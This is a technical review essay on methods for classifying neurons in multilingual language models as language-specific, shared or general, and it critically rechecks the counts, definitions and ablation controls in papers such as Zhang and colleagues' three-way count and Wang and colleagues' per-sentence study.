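Zhang and colleagues added the highest-rate term to the score so that the selection would include neurons with fairly high entropy, provided they have high activation rates for some languages. In the first version of the paper, the term's weight, λ, is 0.04. An activation rate cannot exceed 1, so the term can lower a score by at most 0.04, while entropy over ten languages can range from 0 to 2.30. The effect on ranking is even smaller, because only differences between neurons matter. The term lowers the score of a neuron with a highest rate of 0.9 by only 0.016 more than that of a neuron with a highest rate of 0.5.

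λ would have to be about 1.7 for B to overtake D in the ranking. With λ at 0.04, the score ranks neurons almost exactly as entropy alone would, except where two neurons are nearly tied. The new part of the first version is therefore the language count, since the score hardly changes which neurons are selected.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* followed the published version, which sets λ automatically, and got values of 0.297 for SmolLM3-3B, 0.341 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.441 for Qwen3-4B. These are 7 to 11 times the original 0.04, so the automatic procedure can give the highest rate substantial weight. The value of 0.04 may still have been right for the mathematics models in the original paper, since the later study used different models, seven languages and 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia per language.

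With λ at 0.341, for instance, a neuron that is active on every token in four languages and inactive elsewhere scores 1.05. It ranks just ahead of a neuron that is active on a tenth of tokens in three languages and inactive elsewhere, which scores 1.06. By entropy alone, the second neuron would rank well ahead, with 1.10 against 1.39 for the first. The five invented neurons still keep the same order, because their entropies are too far apart for this value of λ to change it.

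### Two versions of one paper

Zhang and colleagues posted their paper on 27 May 2025 and revised it on 24 November. The revised text then appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. The versions describe the scheme differently:

| | May 2025 | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | lowest 5% of scores | lowest 1% of scores |
| λ | 0.04 | set automatically |
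| τ | 0.5 | top 5% of all activation rates |
| Neurons with N = *l* | language-agnostic | general |

In the first version, Zhang and colleagues chose λ and τ based on results on development sets, which are data reserved for tuning. In the published version, they took the 1% and the percentile threshold from LAPE, which makes the two methods easier to compare.

Both versions use the same criterion for the third category, high activation rates in all the languages tested, but one calls these neurons "language-agnostic" and the other calls them "general". Both names suggest more than a count can establish. "Language-agnostic" suggests that language makes no difference to the neuron, but C is active on 90% of English tokens and only 60% of Japanese ones. Zhang and colleagues write that general neurons encode "universal knowledge which is independent of a specific language", but the activation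 rates do not show that a neuron encodes any knowledge. A neuron whose gate opens on most tokens, whatever the text is about, would also meet the criterion.

The first version also groups language-specific and language-related neurons under the name "language neurons". The published version mostly lists the two categories separately but still uses the older term in places.

The tables of neuron counts are the same in both versions, although cutting the selection from 5% to 1% should leave a fifth as many neurons. Both versions list an average of 613 language-specific and 2,006 language-related neurons for each language other than English, and 46 and 603 for English. The changes in these counts after training on a few languages are also identical, as are the percentages of neurons that stay the same across datasets and after training.

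The counts themselves suggest which settings produced them. They come from MistralMathOctopus, a version of Mistral 7B trained on mathematics problems in several languages. Mistral 7B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in total, so a 1% selection contains about 4,590 neurons and a 5% selection about 22,900. A language-specific neuron belongs to exactly one language, which means that we can add up the counts without counting any neuron twice:

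46 + 9 × 613 = 5,563

The language-specific neurons alone make up more than 1% of the model. The language-related neurons account for 18,657 assignments (603 + 9 × 2,006), counting each neuron once for every language it belongs to. Since each belongs to two to nine languages, there are between about 2,070 and 9,330 of them. Together, the two categories contain between about 7,600 and 14,900 neurons, which fits within a 5% selection but not a 1% selection.

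The simplest explanation is that the tables still use the first version's settings. The counts might instead cover every neuron in the model, selected or not, in which case neither the percentage nor λ would affect them. But τ still would, and the 95th percentile is unlikely to be so close to 0.5 that none of the averages change.

The published counts give another reason to doubt that the percentile threshold produced them. With ten languages, the model has about 4.59 million activation rates, and the rule places 5% of them, or about 229,000, above τ. If Zhang and colleagues had reapplied the rule after further training, that total would have stayed the same. They report how the number of neurons at each N from 1 to 10 changed. Multiplying each change by its N and adding the results shows that the trained model has about 16,100 more rates above the threshold than the original. Either τ stayed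 fixed for both models, or the counts leave out many neurons that lost languages.

This matters for reproducing the counts or comparing them with another model's, but it doesn't affect the definitions. It is safer to assume that the counts come from the May 2025 settings.

### Setting λ, finding general neurons and N = 0

The paper leaves three points to the implementation and links to a code repository. One is how to choose λ. Zhang and colleagues write that they set it automatically so that general neurons are not identified as language-specific, or as "language-related neurons shared by all *l* languages". But by their definition, no language-related neuron can be shared by all *l* languages.

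They probably mean that λ must keep every neuron with N = *l* out of the selection. A larger λ gives more weight to high activation rates, which neurons active for every language tend to have. These neurons would enter the selection if λ were too large, so the condition sets an upper limit on λ but does not determine its value. If we select the three lowest-scoring of the five invented neurons, we get A, B and D for any λ from 0 to about 1.76, where C replaces D. Perhaps the procedure takes the largest λ that works, which would explain why the later study's values are well above zero, but the text contains no such rule.

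It is also unclear where the general neurons come from. The text introduces N as a count for "each selected neuron", which suggests that all three categories come from the selection. But if λ excludes neurons with N = *l* from the selection, the general neurons must come from the rest of the model. The numbers fit this reading. A 1% selection of about 4,590 neurons, none of them active for more than nine languages, can account for at most 41,300 of the 229,000 rates above the percentile threshold, so at least 82% of the strong activity is outside the selection. Some of it must belong to general neurons, but much of it may belong to neurons with N = 7 or 8. If the scheme includes only neurons with N = *l* from outside the selection, then the neurons there that are strongly active for most but not all languages have no category.

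A neuron that is below the threshold for every language (N = 0) has no category either, because Zhang and colleagues define the categories only for N from 1 to 10. This doesn't matter in practice for E, whose score is too high for selection. But the rarely active version of A described earlier, with rates a hundred times smaller, would score about 0.78 with λ at 0.34. It would rank behind A and D but ahead of B, so it could be selected while B is left out.

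LAPE removes such neurons before it ranks the rest, but the three-way paper does not mention this step. Without it, we would expect many selected neurons to have N = 0, because rarely active neurons with low entropy are common. In the later study, few selected neurons could have N = 0. The language-specific and language-related neurons in Llama-3.1-8B total 4,530, which is 57 short of a full 1% selection, and those in SmolLM3-3B fall short by 171.

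The small number of missing neurons suggests that the later study first removed rarely active neurons, as LAPE does. But if it used the same threshold for that step and for the count, no selected neuron could have N = 0, so the missing neurons would have to be active for all seven languages. The study's definition of language-related neurons requires only N > 1, so it would have included those neurons.

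## What the three-way count shows in two mathematics models

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what changes inside a model when training brings its languages closer together. They call this training multilingual alignment, where "alignment" means agreement between languages rather than with human values.

Zhang and colleagues studied two models, MistralMathOctopus-7B and MetaMathOctopus-7B, which She, Zou and colleagues (2024) had built in *MAPO*. The first is based on Mistral 7B and the second on LLaMA-2 7B. Each had learned to solve mathematics problems in English before She and colleagues trained it on school-level word problems in nine other languages. Zhang and colleagues tested the models in the same ten languages on two problem sets: MGSM, with 250 problems per language, and MSVAMP, with 1,000. The models' training data included problems of the MGSM type but none from MSVAMP, so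 results on MSVAMP show whether a finding carries over to problems from another source.

The activation rates come from answers full of numerals and arithmetic signs, which look the same in every language. A neuron's rates may therefore be more alike across languages than they would be on prose.

### Training towards the English answer

MistralMathOctopus solves 75.6% of the MGSM problems in English and 43.6% in Bengali. MAPO, short for multilingual-alignment-as-preference optimization, exploits this gap by using the model's own English answers as a guide for the other languages. For Chinese, it works as follows:

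1. The model answers a problem several times in Chinese and also in English.
2. A separate translation model takes each Chinese answer and calculates how probable the English answer is as its translation. This probability is the alignment score.
3. Any two Chinese answers form a pair, in which the one with the higher score is preferred. Five answers make ten pairs.
4. The model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the others.

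DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its earlier self. For an answer *y*, let the gain be ln(probability of *y* now / probability of *y* under the frozen copy). The loss for one pair is

−ln σ(β × [gain of the preferred answer − gain of the other answer])

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant, 0.1 in She and colleagues' experiments. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the other.

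In one example problem, 182 students want mashed potatoes on the menu, and 166 more want bacon than mashed potatoes. In English the model added the numbers and got 348, but in Chinese it subtracted them and got 16. After training, its Chinese solution matched the English one.

This procedure doesn't check whether an answer is right, so a wrong English answer pulls the Chinese ones towards the same mistake. Even so, three rounds raised MistralMathOctopus's average MGSM score over the ten languages from 58.0% to 67.3%. When She and colleagues instead trained the model on its own solutions that reached the correct result, its score fell to 55.4%.

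Zhang and colleagues used a lighter version. They trained small added matrices instead of the full weights, for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, where She and colleagues had used 128 pairs per step. (Their formula has the translation running from English into the other language, but they generated the pairs with the original scripts, so the training probably used the direction described above.)

### What removing each category costs

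Before any of this training, Zhang and colleagues deactivated each language's neurons in MistralMathOctopus and measured accuracy on MGSM. They first deactivated only the language-specific neurons, then the language-related ones as well, and finally the general ones too. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the language whose neurons they deactivated.

| Language | Specific | Specific and related | Specific, related and general |
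|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | −1 | −12 |
| Russian | −3 | −42 | −48 |
| Spanish | +1 | −4 | −26 |
| French | −6 | −15 | −25 |
| German | −5 | −18 | −34 |
| Chinese | −1 | −38 | −44 |
| Japanese | 0 | −53 | −54 |
| Bengali | −9 | −36 | −38 |
| Thai | −22 | −52 | −54 |
| Swahili | +1 | −2 | −33 |

For most languages, removing the language-specific neurons had little effect on accuracy in that language. It changed accuracy in the other languages by −3 to +4 points, which gives an idea of the noise, and only Thai, Bengali, French and German lost more than that when their own neurons were removed. Removing the language-related neurons as well raised the average loss from 4.4 points to 26.1. Accuracy in Japanese fell almost to zero, although removing its specific neurons alone had made no measurable difference.

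This is the paper's best evidence that the new category matters, but part of the effect comes from the number of neurons removed. If the average counts given earlier (613 specific and 2,006 related neurons for a language other than English) apply to this experiment, removing the specific neurons lowered scores by about 0.8 points per hundred neurons, and removing both kinds lowered them by about 1.1. A fairer test would remove equal numbers of each kind. The grids also have no row for randomly chosen neurons, though the results for other languages partly make up for this. Removing the specific and related neurons for Russian lowered no other language's score by more than 7 points, so the damage to Russian is not just due to the number of neurons removed.

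Accuracy in Japanese fell by 53 points, but the score requires an answer to be both correct and in Japanese, so it is unclear whether it fell because the model reasons worse or because it no longer answers in Japanese.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing a language's related neurons "doesn't cause significant impacts" on other languages. Their own grid supports this for the European languages, but not for four of the Asian ones:

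| Specific and related neurons removed | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −38 | −19 | −4 | −15 |
| Japanese | −23 | −53 | −6 | −29 |
| Bengali | −3 | −32 | −36 | −40 |
| Thai | −2 | −20 | −18 | −52 |

Removing the Bengali neurons lowered the Thai score more than the Bengali score, at least in absolute points. It also lowered the Japanese score by 32 points, while removing the Japanese neurons lowered the Bengali score by only 6. Both removals include every selected neuron that Bengali and Japanese share, so a shared neuron can evidently matter much more to one of its languages than to another. The language count doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends only on whether each language's rate exceeds τ.

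The general neurons are easiest to judge from the English row of the full grid. Removing English's specific and related neurons has almost no effect on any language. When the general neurons are removed too, every language loses between 12 and 24 points, English the least and Japanese the most, so nearly all of that loss is due to the general neurons. The model uses these neurons in all ten languages, but neither the losses nor the neurons' activation rates show that they hold "universal knowledge".

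### Four stages of processing

Earlier researchers had divided a multilingual model's work into three stages: it turns the input into a common representation, reasons in that representation, and turns the result into the output language. Zhang and colleagues counted each kind of neuron in every layer and split the last stage in two:

| Stage | Specific and related neurons | General neurons |
|---|---|---|
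| Understanding (first layers) | peak | relatively few |
| Reasoning in a shared space (middle layers) | nearly absent | dominant |
| Moving to the output language (late layers) | second peak | fewest |
| Choosing words (last layer) | more in total, with specific and related moving in opposite directions | maximum |

The fourth stage is there because general neurons become numerous again in the last layer, just when the model has to produce words in one particular language. Zhang and colleagues speculate that this is related to the vocabulary, since the model picks its next token from a single list for all languages.

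The published paper is inconsistent about the first layers. It describes the first stage as having relatively few general neurons, but calls their maximum in the last layer "consistent with the behavior in the early layers". Both descriptions could be true if the number of general neurons starts high in the first layer and drops within the next few. The May 2025 version contains only the first description. In both versions, general neurons dominate in the middle layers and increase in the last layer, so those parts of the profile are safer to rely on.

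Zhang and colleagues present similar profiles for MetaMathOctopus, and for MistralMathOctopus on MSVAMP. The labels "understanding" for the first layers and "reasoning" for the middle ones come from the earlier three-stage account. The counts are compatible with those labels but do not establish them. Using a single τ for all layers may also shape the profile, because how often gates open varies with depth. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that gates in Llama-3.1-8B are above zero about twice as often in the first layer as in the middle ones.

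### Counts before and after training

After MAPO training, MistralMathOctopus had fewer specific neurons and more related and general ones. Zhang and colleagues give the change for every language count N:

| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | −486 | −236 | +62 | +154 | +209 | +161 | +201 | +200 | +171 | +971 |

The number of language-related neurons rises by 922 in total across N = 2 to N = 9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training encourages the model to develop and use shared neurons instead of language-specific ones. They attribute the 971 additional general neurons to better common knowledge of the task.

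The growth in language-related neurons came from those shared by three or more languages. Neurons shared by exactly two became rarer, as language-specific neurons did. If language-related neurons were a natural kind that training favours, we would not expect those shared by only two languages to become rarer.

Training could also have produced these numbers just by making gates open a little more often in every language. With τ fixed, neurons would then move to higher counts, leaving N = 1 and N = 2 and accumulating at N = 10, the maximum. Consistent with this, the largest increase in the table is at N = 10, and the changes add up to 1,407 more neurons that are strongly active for at least one language. Comparing the model's average activation rate before and after training would show how much of the change this explains.

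The layer-by-layer changes follow the four stages. General neurons increased in the middle layers and the last layer, and decreased in the first layers, where specific and related neurons became more common. In the late layers other than the last, related neurons tended to replace specific ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment activates the right neurons at each stage. But the changes are small, with the largest around 150 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer.

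Most neurons also kept their category. Zhang and colleagues report an overlap of 95.6% between the language-specific neurons before and after training, and 92.1% for language-related ones. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the table. The original model has about 5,560 language-specific neurons, so after a net loss of 486, at most 91% of them could still be language-specific. Either the overlap is a percentage of the smaller, trained set, or the two results come from different training runs.

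### Languages left out of the training

Training on a few languages can also improve others, which Zhang and colleagues call spontaneous multilingual alignment. They trained one copy of MistralMathOctopus on Chinese and German pairs and another on Swahili and Thai pairs. These are the percentages of MGSM problems that each copy solved, with the trained languages in bold:

| Language | Before | After Chinese and German | After Swahili and Thai |
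|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 43.6 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Thai | 53.2 | 55.6 | **58.8** |
| Swahili | 50.4 | 59.2 | **59.2** |
| Japanese | 55.6 | 56.8 | 56.4 |
| Chinese | 59.6 | **64.0** | 68.4 |
| Russian | 59.2 | 71.2 | 68.4 |
| German | 61.2 | **66.8** | 69.2 |
| Spanish | 62.8 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| French | 56.8 | 69.2 | 70.4 |
| English | 75.6 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Average | 57.8 | 63.6 | 64.7 |

Languages left out of the training data did at least as well as those included. After training on Chinese and German, the model gained 5.0 points on average in those two languages and 6.9 in the seven others besides English. Swahili reached 59.2% whether or not it was in the training data, and Chinese did better when it was not. What the model learned does not seem specific to the trained languages.

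Training on more languages did not help either. Training on Chinese alone brought the average to 64.1%, while training on all nine languages brought it to only 62.0%. The fixed training budget may be part of the reason, since 1,000 steps at 16 pairs per step cover 16,000 pairs, less than a fifth of the 90,000 available for nine languages.

The gains were smaller on MSVAMP, where training on Chinese and German raised the average from 64.4% to 66.4%. She et al. had measured 59.0% for the same model on the same problems without this training, so how the test was run affected the score more than the training did.

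How did the neurons change? Zhang and colleagues give averages per language for the Chinese and German run:

| Languages | Change in specific neurons | Change in related neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and German | −37 | +232 |
| Others | −36 | +205 |

That is about 6% fewer language-specific neurons than the average of 613, and 10 to 12% more language-related neurons than the average of 2,006. These changes differ little between trained and untrained languages. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that the untrained languages improved because they now share more neurons with the trained ones.

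For that to be the cause, the new related neurons would have to be shared with Chinese or German, and the better answers would have to depend on them. The averages don't show either, and a neuron newly shared by French and Spanish would also count as a new related neuron. There is also no language-by-language comparison, though the accuracy gains range from 1.2 points for Japanese to 12.4 for French. One could test the explanation by deactivating only the new related neurons in the trained model and seeing whether French accuracy falls back towards 56.8%. The counts and the accuracy changed during the same training, but either could have changed without the other.

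The definitions also make one language's counts depend on neurons' rates for other languages. Suppose a neuron has a rate of 0.60 for French, 0.49 for Chinese and very little for any other language. With τ at 0.5, it is specific to French. If training raises the Chinese rate to 0.51, French loses a specific neuron and gains a related one, even though the neuron's behaviour on French has not changed. This could account for much of the fall in specific neurons among untrained languages, but for only a small part of the rise in related ones. Each untrained language gained about 170 neurons across the two categories combined, and moving neurons from one category to the other cannot change that total.

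These averages also imply much smaller changes than the table of N does. If each language-related neuron is counted once for every language it belongs to, the increase is about 6,900 in the table of N and roughly 2,100 in these averages. The two tables must describe different training runs or different sets of neurons, so their numbers should not be combined.

### Why English has so few neurons

In MistralMathOctopus, English has only 46 language-specific neurons and 603 language-related ones, far fewer than the other languages have on average. Removing all of them lowers English accuracy by only one point. Tang and colleagues had earlier found the same shortage of English neurons using LAPE.

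Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that English has many related neurons, but that they are counted as general because the model uses English as a pivot and so shares them with almost all other languages. Strictly, a neuron shared with almost all languages is still related, but the selection rarely picks such neurons, which could also lower English's count.

The deactivation results only partly fit the hypothesis. English depends far more on general neurons than on its own, losing 12 points when the general neurons are deactivated but only one when its own are. Yet every other language loses more than English without the general neurons, and from a lower starting score. If these were largely English neurons that other languages also use, we might expect English to lose the most. The experiment cannot rule out that English loses less because its high score makes it more robust.

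A more direct check would be to count how often English is among the languages of neurons with N = 8 or 9. If the hypothesis is right, English should almost never be missing. Alternatively, English may have neurons of its own whose gates tend to be negative on English text, so an above-zero test would miss them. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* gives evidence for this from other models.

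### Stability across problem sets and models

When Zhang and colleagues measured the rates on MSVAMP instead of MGSM, the language-specific neurons overlapped by 80.7% and the language-related ones by 92.3%. The overlap expected by chance is well under 1%, since each language's neurons are a small part of the model. The labels therefore reflect a stable property of the neurons, at least across these two collections of word problems.

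Still, nearly a fifth of the specific neurons changed label between two fairly similar kinds of text. Related neurons kept their label more often, but this may have little to do with how they work. A specific neuron keeps its label only if its count stays at exactly one, while a related neuron can go from three languages to six and remain related. Measuring the overlap between arithmetic answers and, say, news articles would be a stricter test of whether these neurons handle a language in general or only arithmetic in that language.

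MetaMathOctopus has a different base from MistralMathOctopus, but it adds less independent evidence than a less similar model would. Both models had the same training in multilingual mathematics, in the same ten languages, and both have about 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues list the use of only two models and two datasets as a limitation. The counts might differ in a general-purpose model without this training. MAPO might also change the counts differently in such a model, because both Octopus models had already learned from translated solutions to the same problems before the first count.

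## Classifying neurons one sentence at a time

LAPE and the three-way count both use activation rates, which measure how often a neuron is active in a language but not which content activates it. A neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 60% of Chinese tokens might respond to the same ideas in both languages or to different ones. Wang and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they gave the model the same sentence in every language and compared each neuron's values one sentence at a time. They published the method in June 2024, a year before the three-way count, and revised the paper that October.

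### Four types for one sentence

Wang and colleagues record each neuron's value only at the last token of each translation. They argue that statistics over all tokens capture only part of a sentence's meaning.

Let *P*ₖ be the set of neurons in a layer whose value is above zero at the last token of the version in language *k*. The four types are:

- All-shared: the neuron is in *P*ₖ for every language (the intersection of the sets).
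- Partial-shared: it is in at least two of the sets, but not all of them.
- Specific: it is in exactly one.
- Non-activated: it is in none, so its value is zero or negative in every language.

The only threshold is zero and there is no selection step, so every neuron gets a type, which may change with the next sentence. Here is an invented neuron on five sentences in three languages:

| Sentence | English | French | Chinese | Type |
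|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | off | partial-shared |
| 2 | on | off | on | partial-shared |
| 3 | off | on | on | partial-shared |
| 4 | on | off | on | partial-shared |
| 5 | off | on | off | specific |

The neuron is active on three of the five sentences in each language. A corpus count with τ at 0.5 would classify it as language-agnostic, but it is not all-shared on any of the five. With ten languages, a neuron active on 60% of sentences in each would be all-shared on 60% of sentences if its state depended only on the content, and on 0.6% if its states in the ten languages were independent.

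Conversely, neuron E from the earlier tables has an activation rate of 0.20 in every language, so it has no category in the three-way scheme. But if it responds to the same fifth of the content in every language (sentences about capital cities, say), it is all-shared on exactly those sentences. "Shared" can therefore mean either often active in every language or active on the same content in every language. The second meaning is closer to what people mean by shared knowledge, but activation rates can't establish it.

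### Three tasks and their last tokens

Most of the experiments use the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ, which is BLOOM after further training to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues repeated parts of the work on BLOOM itself, XGLM, the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B and mT0. Their ten languages were English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Thai, Turkish, Vietnamese and Chinese, and they used three tasks:

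- XNLI gives the model a premise and a second statement, and asks whether that statement is true, false or inconclusive. It covers all the languages except Portuguese.
- Fact probing asks the model to complete sentences such as "The capital of France is".
- Knowledge editing puts a made-up fact in the prompt in one language and asks about it in another. The model should answer according to the made-up fact.

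The mix of neuron types differed sharply between tasks. In fact probing, more than 20% of neurons were partial-shared and less than 1% were all-shared. XNLI and knowledge editing involved far more all-shared neurons. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning relies more on shared neurons and fact retrieval more on language-specific ones.

The difference between tasks may instead come from how the prompts end. The XNLI prompt ends in a question mark and the knowledge-editing prompt in a colon, which are much the same in every language. The fact prompt ends in a word, such as "is", "es" or "est". When the last token is the same in all the translations, we would expect a neuron's values there to be more alike, especially in the early layers, where attention has brought in little from the rest of the sentence. Wang and colleagues suspect that punctuation also explains why nearly 99% of neurons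 in BLOOMZ's first layer were non-activated in the XNLI and knowledge-editing tasks. Ending the fact prompts with a colon would show how much of the difference between tasks comes from the last token.

In XNLI and knowledge editing, the number of all-shared neurons peaks in the lower layers and then declines steadily, eventually falling below the number of partial-shared neurons. Zhang and colleagues instead reported that general neurons dominate the middle layers and are most numerous in the last one. The two studies used different models, texts and token positions, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

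Partial sharing also grew as Wang and colleagues added languages, while the all-shared neurons changed only slightly. This growth follows from the definitions, for the same reason as with language-related neurons.

### Does a neuron keep its type?

Wang and colleagues then checked which neurons had the same type on every example in the fact-probing test set. Almost none did. Even among non-activated neurons, which are more than half of the total on a typical example, fewer than 10% stayed non-activated throughout. They conclude that the meaning of the input determines what a neuron does, and they warn against pruning neurons that seem inactive based on a few examples.

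The warning is sound, but the test is extremely strict because a single exception disqualifies a neuron. If a neuron has the same type on 98% of examples and the exceptions fall at random, it has less than a 2% chance of keeping that type across 200 examples. The finding that almost no neuron keeps its type on every example is therefore compatible with most neurons keeping theirs on most examples.

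A more informative measure would be how often a neuron has the same type on two randomly chosen examples, though this would also need a baseline. On XNLI, about 77% of BLOOMZ's neurons are non-activated, 10% are partial-shared, 10% are all-shared and 3% are specific. If types were assigned at random in these proportions, a neuron would have the same type on both examples 61% of the time.

The result is also consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that 81% to 92% of labels stayed the same from one set of mathematics problems to another. A neuron's rate can be 0.6 in both sets even though its state changes from one sentence to the next.

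These results are from 2024, on models that were already old. In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) later tested stability to find out which neurons a small device could leave out of memory. In each layer of Llama-3.2-3B, they took the 40% of neurons with the largest absolute values and compared these sets across batches of ten prompts. Within a task, the sets overlapped by 59% for question answering and 70% for summarisation. Two random sets of that size would overlap by 40%, so which neurons are most active is partly stable and depends partly on the input.

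Their comparison between tasks is harder to use. The overlap is 68% to 72% by one measurement, as high as within a task, and 24% to 26% by another. The lower range is below chance if it is a share of each set, and almost exactly chance if it is a share of all neurons in either set. The study also compares tasks, not languages, so it gives evidence about whether a neuron's activity is stable but not about whether its sharing across languages is stable.

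### Same content or same format?

On XNLI, translations of the same example activate largely the same neurons. In an average language, between 12% and 20% of BLOOMZ's neurons are active. If every neuron were active 15% of the time, independently in each of the nine languages, 23% of neurons would be non-activated and about four in a hundred million would be all-shared. The actual figures are 77% and 10%.

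But some neurons are active more often than others, and some may be active at the end of any XNLI prompt because of its format. One could separate content from format by counting the all-shared neurons again for nine unrelated examples, one per language. Only the extra all-shared neurons found with true translations would reflect shared content. Wang and colleagues did not include this baseline.

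Later researchers supplied one in other forms. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* compared the activation patterns of translations with those of unrelated sentences, and *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that translations are more alike, mostly in the middle layers. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *From Neurons to Semantics*, built a whole measure on the comparison. They turn each neuron into a 1 or a 0, depending on whether its value is above zero, and average these states over the sentence with more weight on later tokens:

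weight of token *t* = *t* / (1 + 2 + … + *T*)

where *T* is the number of tokens. In a four-token sentence the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens count for more because each token in these models can draw only on the ones before it, so the early ones reflect little of the sentence. A sentence and its translation count as aligned if each is more similar to the other than to any other sentence in the set.

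In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons' on/off patterns matched English sentences with their professional translations in both directions 87% of the time for widely used languages and 42% of the time for rarer ones. A format common to all the sentences could not produce these matches, so the patterns carry content across languages. They may not carry much, because a sentence's pattern only has to be slightly closer to its translation's than to any other sentence's, and a small minority of neurons could make that difference.

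Huang and colleagues also provide some support for reading only the last token. They tested how well each version of their score predicted which languages would benefit when a model learned the XNLI task in another language. Averaged over nine models, the correlation was 0.933 with the weighted average and 0.927 with the last token alone, but 0.831 when all tokens counted equally.

The share of aligned sentences was somewhat higher for more closely related languages, at 0.76 for German and French compared with 0.69 for French and Chinese.

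A looser way to hold content fixed is to compare neurons for the same concept across languages. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) finds the 500 neurons most selective for a concept in each language. Any two languages share about 83 of these neurons, or a sixth. Two random sets of 500 from a model with 100,000 neurons would share two or three. The overlap is therefore far larger than chance would produce, but most of the neurons selective for a concept in one language are not among the most selective in another.

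### Removing each type

To see which neurons the model needs, Wang and colleagues set all the neurons of one type to zero and measured accuracy again. These are some of the XNLI results for BLOOMZ, in percent:

| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | English | German | French | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.8 | 41.8 | 49.0 | 34.9 | 51.1 |
| All-shared | 9.85 | 16.7 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 14.5 |
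| Partial-shared | 10.30 | 52.9 | 40.4 | 47.6 | 36.1 | 50.0 |
| Specific | about 3 | 53.7 | 41.7 | 48.9 | 35.3 | 49.3 |

Removing the all-shared neurons lowered the German score from 41.8% to 3.5%, while removing slightly more partial-shared neurons lowered it only to 40.4%. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that all-shared neurons play the key role in producing correct answers.

XNLI has three possible answers, so a model that had lost all understanding but still picked one of them would score about 33%. A score of 3.5% means that the model mostly stopped giving any of the three. The removal broke its ability to answer at all, which is a more basic failure than losing what it knows across languages. (Turkish was barely above guessing to begin with, so it can tell us little about reasoning in any case.)

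The way neurons are selected also creates a problem, because all-shared neurons are by definition active on the tested sentence in every language. Partial-shared neurons are active in only two to eight of the nine languages, so many of them are already inactive for a German sentence, as are most of the specific neurons. Calculating the upper and lower limits shows that all-shared neurons make up between 51% and 79% of the neurons active in an average language. Deactivating more than half of the active neurons would probably damage the model whether or not other languages use the same ones.

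### Are random neurons a fair control?

The revised paper compares each type with neurons chosen at random. The results for LLaMA-2 are the most useful, because there are random sets of several sizes. The last column gives the average XNLI accuracy over the nine languages:

| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.0 |
| Specific | 4.75 | 48.0 |
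| Random | 5 | 47.9 |
| Random | 15 | 45.3 |
| Partial-shared | 17.48 | 48.9 |
| All-shared | 22.42 | 5.2 |
| Random | 25 | 40.8 |
| Random | 55 | 27.0 |
| Non-activated | 55.35 | 13.2 |

Removing a random 25% of neurons lowers the score by 7 points, while removing the all-shared neurons lowers it by 43. But the random set contains only a quarter of the active neurons, whereas the all-shared set contains well over half. The comparison therefore shows that the all-shared neurons matter more than the average neuron, but not that they matter more than other active neurons.

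The partial-shared row is better evidence for Wang and colleagues. The same reasoning about limits implies that these neurons make up roughly 15% to 40% of the active neurons in an average language. Removing them does not lower accuracy, so the number of active neurons removed cannot be the whole explanation.

A neuron's type may depend partly on the size of its values. A neuron whose value is barely above zero in German can easily fall below zero in the French translation and then count as partial-shared or specific. A neuron with a large value is less likely to change sign. The all-shared type would therefore tend to contain the strongly active neurons, even if no neuron had a particular tie to meaning. Wang and colleagues' measurements fit this. They score a neuron's contribution as the size of its value times the length of its output vector, divided by the total for the layer, and the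 average all-shared neuron scores far higher than the average neuron of any other type. When they raised the activity threshold from 0 to 0.5, none of the three active types made up more than a few percent of any layer, so most of the active values must have been small.

A fair control would remove random neurons that are active on the same sentence, in the same layers and with values of similar size, but that are not all-shared. There may not be enough of them for an exact match. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used similar matching for its language neurons, as described earlier. In its search for the few neurons that a model cannot do without, *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) also tested random neurons from the same part of the layer and neurons with unusually large weights. It then increased the random set until the model collapsed.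 In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, that took nearly 10% of all neurons, counting units in the attention part as neurons.

A handful of critical neurons could also explain the collapse. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models and found that removing as few as three units could make a 72-billion-parameter model collapse. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, removing five raised perplexity from 11 to more than a million. The method identified the same units with any text longer than ten tokens. If BLOOMZ and LLaMA-2 have such units, and the units' values are positive on every prompt, all of them would be in the all-shared set. A random 15% of the model would contain a given three only about once in 300 draws, so random removal would look harmless. This is a conjecture, since Qin and colleagues did not test these two models and seem to count neurons differently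 (1.1 billion of them in the largest model). One could test it by removing all the all-shared neurons except the few most influential.

### The neurons that count as inactive

Removing the non-activated 76.73% of neurons in BLOOMZ hurts performance about as much as removing a random 75%, although Wang and colleagues write that a non-activated neuron leaves the residual stream unchanged, which should make it the safest kind to remove. In LLaMA-2, removing the non-activated neurons lowers the average to 13.2%, compared with 27.0% after removing a random set of the same size. German drops to 13.8%, compared with 30.2% after random removal. Only in English does random removal do slightly more damage.

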